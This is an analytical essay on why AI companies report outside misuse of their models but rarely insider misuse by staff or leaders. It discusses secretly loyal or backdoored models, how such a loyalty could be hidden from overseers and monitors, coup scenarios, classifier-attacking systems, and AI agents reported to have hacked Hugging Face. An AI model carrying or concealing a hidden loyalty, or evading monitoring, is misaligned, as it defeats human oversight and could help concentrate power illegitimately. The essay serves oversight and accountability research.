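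Progress since then has weakened this objection for AI research, but not for robot armies. Davidson argues in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that attacks on a model's training could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By the company's measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues' figures imply that staff read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

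They write about the loss of human control over AI. They report that people still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but warn that companies may soon start handing these to AI as well. Leaving such decisions to people isn't enough under the Forethought argument, because those people include the chief executives. A company could keep humans in charge of its AI and still have too few people involved to check one another.

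*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty could be catastrophic only if it met three conditions. The model must be loyal in the way its principal intended, able to hide this from overseers, and both capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. According to the paper, models already meet the loyalty condition, or nearly do, and will be capable enough when AI can automate AI research. Concealment is the least certain condition, because developers can monitor a model's reasoning and communications far more closely than anyone can monitor a human spy.

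### Whether armies, courts and rivals would stop it

Even very capable AI would have to overcome institutions that have long protected established democracies. Davidson told AXRP that military coups are very rare in such countries and that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law. He is less confident about elected leaders who gradually weaken the courts and the legislature. 80,000 Hours points out that voters, the media and civil society would fight to keep their power if they could see what was happening.

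Davidson answers that a coup doesn't need most of the army. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that everyone else has already accepted them. A small force can therefore win if the rest stand aside. If 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that might be enough. Courts have no forces of their own, so their rulings also depend on other people being willing to enforce them.

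But Davidson himself gives good reasons to doubt that a company could do this. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems rather than put one chatbot in charge of every drone. Contractors and security staff who already watch for foreign spies would review the designs. Making all that equipment obey one person might be impossible. An executive would also have to worry about leaving evidence, since someone could run a newly discovered test on a stored copy of the model years later, or go through the old training records.

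Fear of the AI itself might deter some leaders from misusing it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that an executive who knew a model could hide one loyalty should worry that it was hiding another. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could have much better tests than outsiders and might have decided to release the model anyway. But he agreed that this worry could discourage a company from rushing its AI into the military.

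Some of the same features make a secret loyalty easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. A secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, so auditors can test how a model treats each plausible one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority principals, plus 500 to 2,000 more if everyone with the relevant access inside AI companies is included. Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they could check each other's work. The company could also read the instructions its staff give to AI researchers and dismiss anyone it caught.

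These defences work much better against an engineer than against a chief executive. To stop an executive, someone has to be willing to read the executive's instructions and able to intervene, and the executive may control that person's job. Forethought therefore wants security that works against even the most senior insiders, and outside auditors with access to training data and a model's internals. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks this would be harder if they were already well established and reduced productivity only slightly.

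### Forecasts and records of events

It may seem unfair to compare the work of Davidson and his colleagues with a threat report. OpenAI and Anthropic publish case studies of what people have done with their models, whereas Davidson and his colleagues describe a coup that might happen but hasn't, so a company can't write a case study of it.

Companies can't publish case studies of misuse that hasn't happened, but they publish plenty about other harms that haven't happened. Anthropic's risk reports discuss sabotage by its models at length. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from OpenAI that self-improving AI could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. If companies can assess the risk that a model will act against them before it happens, they can also assess the risk that an executive will misuse one.

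Another reason not to wait is that a well-hidden loyalty might leave nothing visible until the model acted on it, by which time later models might share it. Outside misuse, by contrast, often comes to light because it leaves victims, posts or suspicious accounts. But the difficulty of detecting a secret loyalty is not evidence that one exists, and no test could persuade someone who treats every clean audit as a sign of better concealment. It's more reasonable to ask whether a company's tests would have found a loyalty if there had been one. Answering that requires trying the tests on models with known loyalties, as Kwon and colleagues propose.

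Some of the results may be better left unpublished. 80,000 Hours warns that detailed descriptions of how a small group could seize power might give ambitious people ideas or set off a scramble to act first. Closer government oversight of companies could also make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. 80,000 Hours recommends concentrating on work that is hard to abuse, such as audits and transparency, and being more careful with detailed accounts of the threat. These concerns give a company good reason to withhold a list of its weaknesses, but little reason to say nothing about its defences.

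Forethought recommends that developers assess the risk of an AI-enabled coup and publish redacted versions of their assessments, with auditors checking that the redactions are appropriate. It also wants a designated team at each company to try to obtain a model without safeguards and to insert a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible. A company could report how often the team succeeded and whether anyone noticed, without accusing any employee or revealing the team's methods.

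## The view that insider misuse calls for different handling

An AI company could agree to assess what its leaders might do with future models and still have good reasons not to publish case studies about its staff. On this view, outside misuse is common and other people can act on published reports of it, while insider misuse is rare and best left to those with the authority to investigate an employee. These differences would mostly justify the gap between what companies publish about outside misuse and what they publish about insider misuse.

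Anthropic has explained why it publishes cases of misuse by outsiders and why it redacts details of its own security. It didn't offer either explanation as a defence of silence about misuse by insiders, but both can support such a defence.

### Who can use a published case

Anthropic hopes its September 2026 threat report will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Its cyber cases suggest this is realistic, because methods spread quickly. By September 2026, the largely automated method behind the espionage campaign of November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In another case, criminals probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An AI company that reads about this can check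 whether its own customers' keys have been stolen.

Companies also see different parts of the same operation. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage tampered with hotel wifi to deliver malware to guests. Microsoft described the technique in July 2026, and two months later Anthropic described how the group used Claude.

Fewer people can use a report of misuse by an employee. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI used an internal model to write malware for a friend. Google can't search its own accounts for that engineer. OpenAI already knows who the engineer is and can revoke their access and repair whatever control failed. It can also refer a crime to prosecutors, a breach of contract to its personnel department and a case about an executive to the board. These bodies can question people and hear their side, which a threat team reading account records usually can't.

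But some insiders do move between companies. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its latest Data Breach Investigations Report, describes North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs, some holding several at once. Other researchers have found these workers turning to AI-focused jobs. If an employer dismisses such a worker quietly, the next employer gets no warning. Developers can also share a weakness, which is partly why Anthropic disclosed that its contractor platforms lacked classifiers. The argument is therefore strongest when an employee acted alone and exploited a weakness specific to one company.

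### Names and totals

Privacy and employment law give a company strong reasons not to publish an accusation against an employee. Depending on the country, it might face a claim for defamation or unfair dismissal, break data-protection rules or prejudice a criminal trial. Wrongly describing a researcher as a saboteur could also end their career, a greater harm than a customer suffers when OpenAI wrongly bans their ChatGPT account. Leaving out the name may not help, since specialist teams are small and former colleagues could often guess who it was.

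These are good reasons to withhold names and identifying details, but they don't rule out anonymised totals. According to the summary edition of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), almost a hundred contributors, such as incident-response firms, police forces and insurers, supply anonymised data on security incidents, including those that employees cause. Even very sensitive conduct can be reported without identifying anyone. One contributor to the full report, whose software runs on almost 270,000 work computers, found that about one employee in 500 had opened high-risk material, such as extremist or exploitative content, on a company device.

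For the same report, Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 threat actors it had acted against for breaking its usage policy between March 2025 and February 2026. The company therefore already knows how to share information about misuse without exposing individuals, at least when they are outsiders.

Insider cases are harder to report anonymously when there are few of them. If a company reports one insider case in a year when the press has covered one dismissal, readers may connect the two, perhaps wrongly. The company could avoid this by combining several years of cases, or developers could pool their totals through an organisation they all trust. Pooling would hide which company had the problem, but outsiders would still learn whether insider misuse happens and roughly how often.

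### Secrecy about controls

Publishing details of a control can weaken it, because an employee who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it. Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute describe personnel security as an arms race in which insiders adapt to whatever the defender does (*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, 2025).

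Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives a similar reason for its redactions. The company wants to protect intellectual property and avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. However, it shares the unredacted version with all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The redactions therefore can't be meant to hide information from employees. Anthropic may describe its most sensitive methods of monitoring staff in documents that fewer people see, but the roadmap is evidence only of secrecy towards outsiders.

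When companies report outside misuse, they accept some loss of secrecy. Anthropic named the malware that the Russian espionage group used and published technical indicators to help defenders find it. The group can read these too, and it could probably respond quickly because it already had AI agents that rebuilt its tools whenever a security product detected them. Anthropic presumably decided that the benefit to defenders outweighed that risk. The balance is less favourable for insider cases, because only a few developers would learn much and a company's own dishonest staff would be among the most attentive readers.

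A company can also report how well a control works without explaining how to defeat it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system that attacks the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. On each of eight questions, against each of three generations of classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human attempt from the company's bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic's summary disclosed this unfavorable result without details that would help anyone repeat the attacks. The company could report the results of Forethought's proposed insider tests in the same way.

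Some publicity may even make controls more effective. Martin and Mercer note that some organisations use "deterrence communications" to make potential insiders feel they would be caught. An employee who reads that the company detected four cases last year has more reason to hesitate than one who has never heard of any.

### How common insider misuse is elsewhere

The claim that insider misuse is rare at AI companies may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. The best they can do is look at other industries. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if data reached an unauthorised party, and it follows the VERIS categories in treating employees and independent contractors as internal actors.

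The table gives three possible base rates from Verizon's data. For each rate, the last column shows the probability of finding no insider among the 49 cases from Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 reports if that rate applied to AI companies.

| Breaches counted | Share of all breaches | Chance of none in 49 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any internal actor, including honest mistakes | 12% | 0.2% |
| Deliberate misuse of access | 3.4% | 18% |
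| Deliberate misuse without convenience as a motive | About 1.4% | About 50% |

The 12% figure is a poor measure of how suspicious the companies' silence is, because it includes breaches caused by employees who send a file to the wrong person or leave a database open to the internet. Verizon counted more than twice as many breaches from errors as from deliberate misuse (1,750 against 766).

Even deliberate misuse is often fairly innocent. Verizon found that convenience was a motive in 60% of these breaches, as when someone emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Financial gain was a motive in 33% and espionage in 4%. Removing the convenience cases gives the estimate of 1.4%, assuming that breaches with a known motive are typical of the rest. With either figure for deliberate misuse, it wouldn't be surprising if none of the 49 cases involved an insider. This gives the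 rarity argument some support, although the 49 cases are not a random sample.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that insiders are behaving better. Internal actors' share of breaches fell from 18% in Verizon's previous report to 12% in the latest, but the previous report covered fewer breaches (12,195, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals). Applying each percentage to its report's total gives roughly 2,200 internal breaches in the earlier report and 2,700 in the later one, an increase of about a fifth. Verizon had expanded its bulk collection of data on extortion and espionage campaigns, which added many outside cases. An AI company could similarly lower insiders' share of its reported misuse by publishing more about outsiders.

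### Why these rates don't transfer to AI developers

Most of the insider misuse that worries people at AI companies wouldn't count as a breach. An executive who uses an unreleased model to plan a fight with the board doesn't disclose data to anyone unauthorised, and neither does an engineer who gives a model a secret loyalty. Verizon might record the engineer's action as an incident, a broader category that includes damage to the integrity of an information asset, but wouldn't include it in its percentages for breaches.

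The outside cases differ as well. Ransomware features in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and the outsiders in those cases have to break into the victim's systems. An AI developer invites millions of outsiders to use its models, so it probably has far more outside misuse for every inside case than an ordinary company does. Insiders would then account for a smaller share of its cases than of those in Verizon's data, even if its employees were no more honest than anyone else's.

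Rates also vary a lot between industries. Internal actors account for 5% of breaches in manufacturing, 12% in finance, 19% in healthcare and 22% in education, though Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons. There is no good way to tell where a company like OpenAI would fall in this range.

Organisations disagree about who counts as an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025, preprint) describes how Britain's national authority for personnel security changed its definition in 2023. Previously, an insider was someone who exploited legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intended to. The term now covers anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. The British definition therefore includes former employees, whereas Verizon classes them as external actors. An AI company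 that published a count of insider cases would need to say which people it included.

### What employers miss or don't report

Martin and Mercer think organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide what they do and employers mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of risk. This is an expert judgement, and they don't estimate how many cases employers miss. They also consider the evidence on insider risk generally weak, and describe personnel security as immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security.

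Verizon gives more concrete reasons to suspect under-reporting. Insider breaches are hard to spot in real time because insiders often use access their employer gave them. Reviews of departing employees' activity have uncovered many breaches in Verizon's data, and employers who don't do these reviews have presumably missed some. Verizon also suggests that part of the recent fall in deliberate misuse reflects changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

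The North Korean workers show that a case can stay hidden even after the employer discovers it. Companies don't have to disclose that they hired one, so Verizon's team couldn't count the victims directly. It estimated that the workers had used about 15,000 stolen identities, typically three to five each, which implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Verizon puts the number in the low thousands and says the estimate is very uncertain.

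Many outside attacks also go unreported, so insiders' true share of incidents is higher than their reported share only if insider cases are under-reported more. They probably are, because extortion gangs often publicise their victims to put pressure on them, while an employee who misuses company systems has good reason to hide it and the employer may also prefer to keep it quiet.

An independent evaluator could check a company's claim that insider misuse is rare without making anyone's personnel file public. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support such access, including how to fund the evaluators and protect their independence. Its roadmap doesn't mention personnel cases, so it's unclear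 whether these evaluators could review them.

### Whether it is too early to worry

Another argument for the gap is that the most serious insider scenarios require AI that developers don't yet have, a point Forethought accepted. Anthropic's latest statements support this. The company said in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, and in October its roadmap still placed full automation in the future, though plausibly as soon as early 2027.

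If that is right, nobody should expect a case study of an executive who has used automated researchers to build a secret loyalty. But the argument may soon stop holding, because early 2027 is only a few months after the roadmap's October update. Anthropic expects to have its "eyes on everything" monitoring in place by the time its systems reach this level, so it can't wait until then to study whether that monitoring would catch an executive.

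The argument also doesn't apply to less dramatic abuses, such as spying on a journalist or a rival, which are already possible without fully automated research. Outside users have built surveillance systems and run propaganda campaigns with Claude. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, so an employee with access to one of those could misuse a stronger model than the outsiders had.

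### Employees and leaders

The case for different handling explains fairly well why companies publish so little about individual employees. Reporting on a dismissed engineer raises questions about the engineer's rights that reporting a ban on an anonymous account doesn't, and the details of one engineer's misconduct may help few other defenders. Even a company with nothing to hide might reasonably give the evidence to prosecutors and tell the public very little. But it would have no obvious reason to withhold an anonymised count of cases or the general lesson from a control that failed.

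This argument is harder to apply to leaders, because the people who would investigate them may work for them. Martin and Mercer mention authority over others as an advantage insiders have, but they believe that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a hostile state, could do the most harm. The measures they describe, including vetting, monitoring and confidential reporting channels, depend on an organisation that wants to protect itself from a dishonest member. It's much less clear who would use them against the person in charge.

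Companies could study insider misuse without investigating anyone. They could publish how many people must agree before someone alters a model's training, and which of those approvals the chief executive can waive. They could also run exercises in which a senior manager asks for unmonitored access to a model, and report how often staff refuse. These would be simple examples of the observational studies and experiments on insider risk that Martin and Mercer recommend. Neither requires a suspect, so employment law and the rarity of cases can't explain why companies publish so little research of this kind.

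## The view that companies avoid research that implicates them

Without accusing anyone, companies could test whether an executive can get around their controls, but they publish very little such research. The least charitable explanation is a conflict of interest, since the research would examine the power of the same people who would have to pay for it, supply the data and approve the results.

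When OpenAI exposes a Russian influence operation, it embarrasses the operators and looks competent. If it showed how its own chief executive could misuse an unreleased model, it would embarrass its leaders, give regulators a reason to restrict them and perhaps alarm investors. Investors matter a great deal at the moment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes the AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings.

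Nobody has to be dishonest for these incentives to affect what a company studies, since an executive can sincerely believe that other research is more urgent. A conflict of interest would also explain why companies don't publish anonymised totals of internal misuse, which privacy and employment law can't explain.

### How research goes missing

Critics who accuse a company of avoiding research may mean that managers block or delay findings, that researchers don't propose the work, or that nobody has the task, data and authority to investigate their superiors. The table lists the evidence that would reveal each.

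| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Someone writes a paper and a manager stops or delays it | Drafts, complaints from authors, and review records showing how often the company refused papers on each subject |
| Self-censorship | A researcher thinks of a study and drops it | Anonymous surveys about abandoned ideas, and comparisons of what people published before, during and after their time at the company |
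| No mandate | No one at the company could carry out the study | Job descriptions, reporting lines and access rules showing who may examine an executive's use of models |

Blocking is the easiest to prove, because at least one author knows about it. Self-censorship could be widespread at a company whose review records show no problems, since unwritten papers never reach review.

### What management has held back

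The best-known evidence of blocking is an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead in AI. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that some papers faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals.

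Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer". DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company that only wanted to hide its own faults would have had no reason to withhold that research. According to ITdaily, DeepMind wanted to avoid appearing hostile. Its motives seem to have included commercial secrecy and good relations with rivals as well as its own image. All these articles relay the same Financial Times report, so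 they amount to one piece of evidence.

The accusations against OpenAI concern its economic research. In December 2025 Wired, citing four sources, reported that the company had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's possible harms, such as data on the jobs it could replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says at least two employees reportedly left over this. One was Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who now works at METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

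The team's reporting line gives some support to Cunningham's complaint. Gizmodo reports that the team's head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes a memo that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent to staff shortly after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid research on "hard subjects", but he argued that a company that puts AI into the world must also "build solutions".

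It's reasonable to expect a company that finds a problem to try to fix it. But making Kwon's standard a condition of publication would favour research on problems that OpenAI can easily solve. A researcher who found that nobody at OpenAI could stop the chief executive from misusing a model would have no solution to offer unless the chief executive agreed to limits.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and then advised its leaders on their readiness for highly capable AI, gave a more direct account in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024). He wrote that the limits on publishing had "become too much" for him. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own. He did not always agree with how the company applied them, but he attributed part of the difficulty to its high profile, which meant that people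 reviewed its publications from many angles.

The disputed papers dealt with model performance, trade secrets and the economy. Neither Brundage nor the reports about DeepMind and Cunningham mention a blocked study of a company's power or its leaders' conduct. The evidence shows that managers at two AI companies can hold back inconvenient research and have probably done so. This makes it more plausible that they would hold back research about themselves, but the evidence doesn't show that anyone has written such research.

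### Why researchers might not propose the work

Brundage also wanted to become less biased. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation whose staff he worked with every day, and was sure that some bias had affected his analysis. A researcher in that position may never submit a paper that a manager would want to block.

More of the people who might study AI companies critically are now taking jobs at them. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, names three economists and two philosophers who have left universities for the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind. Median pay for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics is between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim compares these moves to those of regulators who take jobs in the industries they police, and whose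 incentives may shift too subtly for anyone to notice. Comparing what the five academics published before and after they joined could test this idea. If they stopped writing about the power of AI companies, that would be some evidence of self-censorship, although a new job can also change a researcher's interests for innocent reasons.

Fear deters people more than friendship or salary does. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had complained internally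 that METR might not get enough access for an investigation at OpenAI.

OpenAI denies dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns, and its research leaders say they agree that monitoring is important. The researchers deny sharing anything confidential. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns about safety. He is not a neutral witness, and his account is secondhand. But the dismissals could discourage research even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because colleagues can't see the evidence and may become more cautious.

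Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, who had just resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some current staff in Britain then found the same clause in their contracts. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google has removed the lifetime restriction for new hires, but not from existing contracts.

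British law already voids such a clause insofar as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for instance about a crime or a danger to health and safety. That protection might not cover a former employee who wanted to describe how the company chose its research topics. Google says it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Even so, the contracts some insiders signed may partly explain why so few have given accounts, which makes the scarcity of those accounts less reassuring.

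Outside evaluators can also censor themselves. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reports that the investigation took six days instead of the planned two, and that the investigators received a more complete set of records only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

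The two organisations stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. But they admitted that while drafting, editing and redacting, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This admission is unusually direct evidence of self-censorship. The organisations were writing about misbehaving models, and it would presumably be harder to write frankly about the executives who decide whether to invite them back.

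### Who could investigate an executive

If no one at a company has the authority to study its leaders, it may produce no research about them even when its researchers are brave and its reviewers are permissive. The job of OpenAI's threat investigators is to pursue adversaries, and Anthropic's rules on reporting misconduct make no special provision for complaints about the chief executive. Neither fact shows that anyone wanted to protect the leadership, since a company that grew quickly may never have given anyone the task of studying its leaders.

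Jasmine Wang, the third of the dismissed researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI said it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Whoever is right, an employee would be unwise to study how executives use the company's models without written permission, even if she already has access to their records.

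Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who might fill this gap. Dario Amodei said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

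Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The companies have legitimate reason to worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But one safeguard under discussion, having employees watch the evaluators at work, would make it difficult for anyone to speak to the evaluators privately about a superior.

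What evaluators may see matters as much as their right to publish. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and offices, with exceptions that include the designs of its models. Employees can't normally inspect a chief executive's conversations with an unreleased model, so this access might not be enough. If the companies published the terms of these agreements, outsiders could see whether the evaluators have a mandate to examine leaders or only models.

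### What companies gain from exposing outsiders

Reports on outside misuse benefit their publishers in several ways, including by giving them a record of vigilance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had found a previously unknown software flaw, probably with an AI model's help, and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google writes that its "proactive counter discovery may have prevented its use".

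The same page advertises Google's security business to readers the report may have left worried about AI-assisted hackers. A link near the top reads "Contact Us & Get a Demo", and the introduction promotes two of Google's AI tools, Big Sleep, which finds software flaws, and CodeMender, which fixes them.

OpenAI has used its reports to support a political position. Nimmo and colleagues' June 2025 report appeared in the Global Affairs section of the company's website. Its introduction refers to OpenAI's submission to the US government's AI Action Plan and calls for "common-sense rules" and "democratic AI", including preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens". Forethought worries that the leaders of AI companies could use AI in a very similar way, but OpenAI's wording presents concentrated power as a problem with foreign governments.

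Anthropic's reports let it accuse its competitors in public. In September 2026 the company said that seven Chinese laboratories had run campaigns to copy its models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, which it said had relayed customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It made similar allegations against DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others. At about the same time, an American intelligence advisory named six Chinese firms, and Beijing rejected the advisory's claims. If Anthropic's accusations are accurate, it is the victim and has every right to complain. The accusations could also damage its rivals' reputations and strengthen the case for restricting them.

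Anthropic says it published the report out of an obligation to disclose the misuse, and the benefits to the company don't disprove this. A company can welcome good publicity for something it would have done anyway. Google's report also contains material that doesn't help its sales, such as malware that sends a phone's screen contents to a Gemini model and follows the model's instructions. To show that commercial benefit drives the choice of cases, a critic would need evidence such as internal messages about which cases would be well received in Washington, or a well-documented case that the company dropped because it would have embarrassed a customer.

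The gap may also have a less sinister explanation. If threat reports bring in customers and political support, companies will pay for large teams to produce them. Research on insiders brings in neither, so it would remain scarce even if nobody at the company objected to it.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine offers the best measurements of how a company's interests affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Lundh and colleagues, examined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Two assessors screened the papers and extracted the data, and the reviewers combined the results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that sponsored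 and other studies were equally likely to show a given outcome.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product found effective | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
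| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not rated in the summary |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might make no difference to those results. The reviewers found no difference between the two groups on most standard measures of method, but the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). They concluded that the industry has a bias that the usual checks on a study's methods don't explain.

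More recent figures show the same pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. But *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal experiments showed larger benefits from these cholesterol drugs than industry-sponsored ones did. The sponsored experiments still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), although with so few studies that difference could be due to chance.

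This research makes it more plausible that an AI company's interests could distort its publications even when each paper is technically sound, but it can't by itself explain a near-total silence. In the example above, about 36 in 100 studies are still unfavourable with sponsorship, compared with 50 without it. The medical figures also describe existing studies, so they don't address the complaint that certain studies by AI companies don't exist. There is also no independent group for comparison, because a university can run its own trial of a drug but can't test whether Anthropic's chief executive could switch off Anthropic's logs.

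### Undone science

The sociologist Scott Frickel and his collaborators call research that is missing in this way "undone science". *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* quotes a definition of it as research that is "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" but that social movements or civil society organisations often consider worth doing. The article adds that industry often funds a much larger quantity of research supporting the safety and effectiveness of products.

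Research on misuse of AI by AI companies' leaders seems to fit the definition. Forethought and 80,000 Hours have asked for this research, but few people do it, and Strauss and colleagues' count suggests that the companies' research concentrates on other subjects. The threat reports only partly match the industry-funded work in the definition, because they describe how people misuse the companies' products. But they do direct attention to dangers from outside the company.

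The term "undone science" is useful mainly because it separates the absence of research from its cause, so a critic can show that research is missing without having to prove that anyone conspired to suppress it. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases, which mainstream medicine long neglected until patients' associations won attention for them. The reasons it lists for neglect include a lack of profit and excessive cost. Calling research undone also doesn't establish that it deserves to be done, since campaigners can be wrong about what matters.

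### Whether silence deepens with rank

If conflict of interest explains the gap, we should expect companies to disclose the most about misbehaving models, less about misconduct by junior staff, and the least about misconduct by leaders. A company can present a misbehaving model as a technical problem that its researchers are solving, and the report may even advertise the model's capabilities. It can dismiss a dishonest contractor and describe the new controls. It has no comfortable way to report that its chief executive misused a model, and the chief executive may have a say in whether the company reports it.

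Part of this pattern would appear without any conflict of interest, because staff have privacy and employment rights that models lack, and those rights are a reason to disclose less about staff. Comparing disclosure about junior staff with disclosure about leaders is more informative, because both groups have these rights. Even then, a simple count of cases would mislead, since a company has far fewer executives than engineers and contractors.

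A fairer comparison would calculate the disclosure share separately for each rank. It could also include research that doesn't depend on anyone having misbehaved, such as tests of whether an insider could secretly alter a model. If a company publishes that test for engineers, privacy is no reason to leave it out for executives. If a company published both, or was the first to reveal serious misuse by one of its own leaders, that would be strong evidence against the view that companies avoid research that implicates them.

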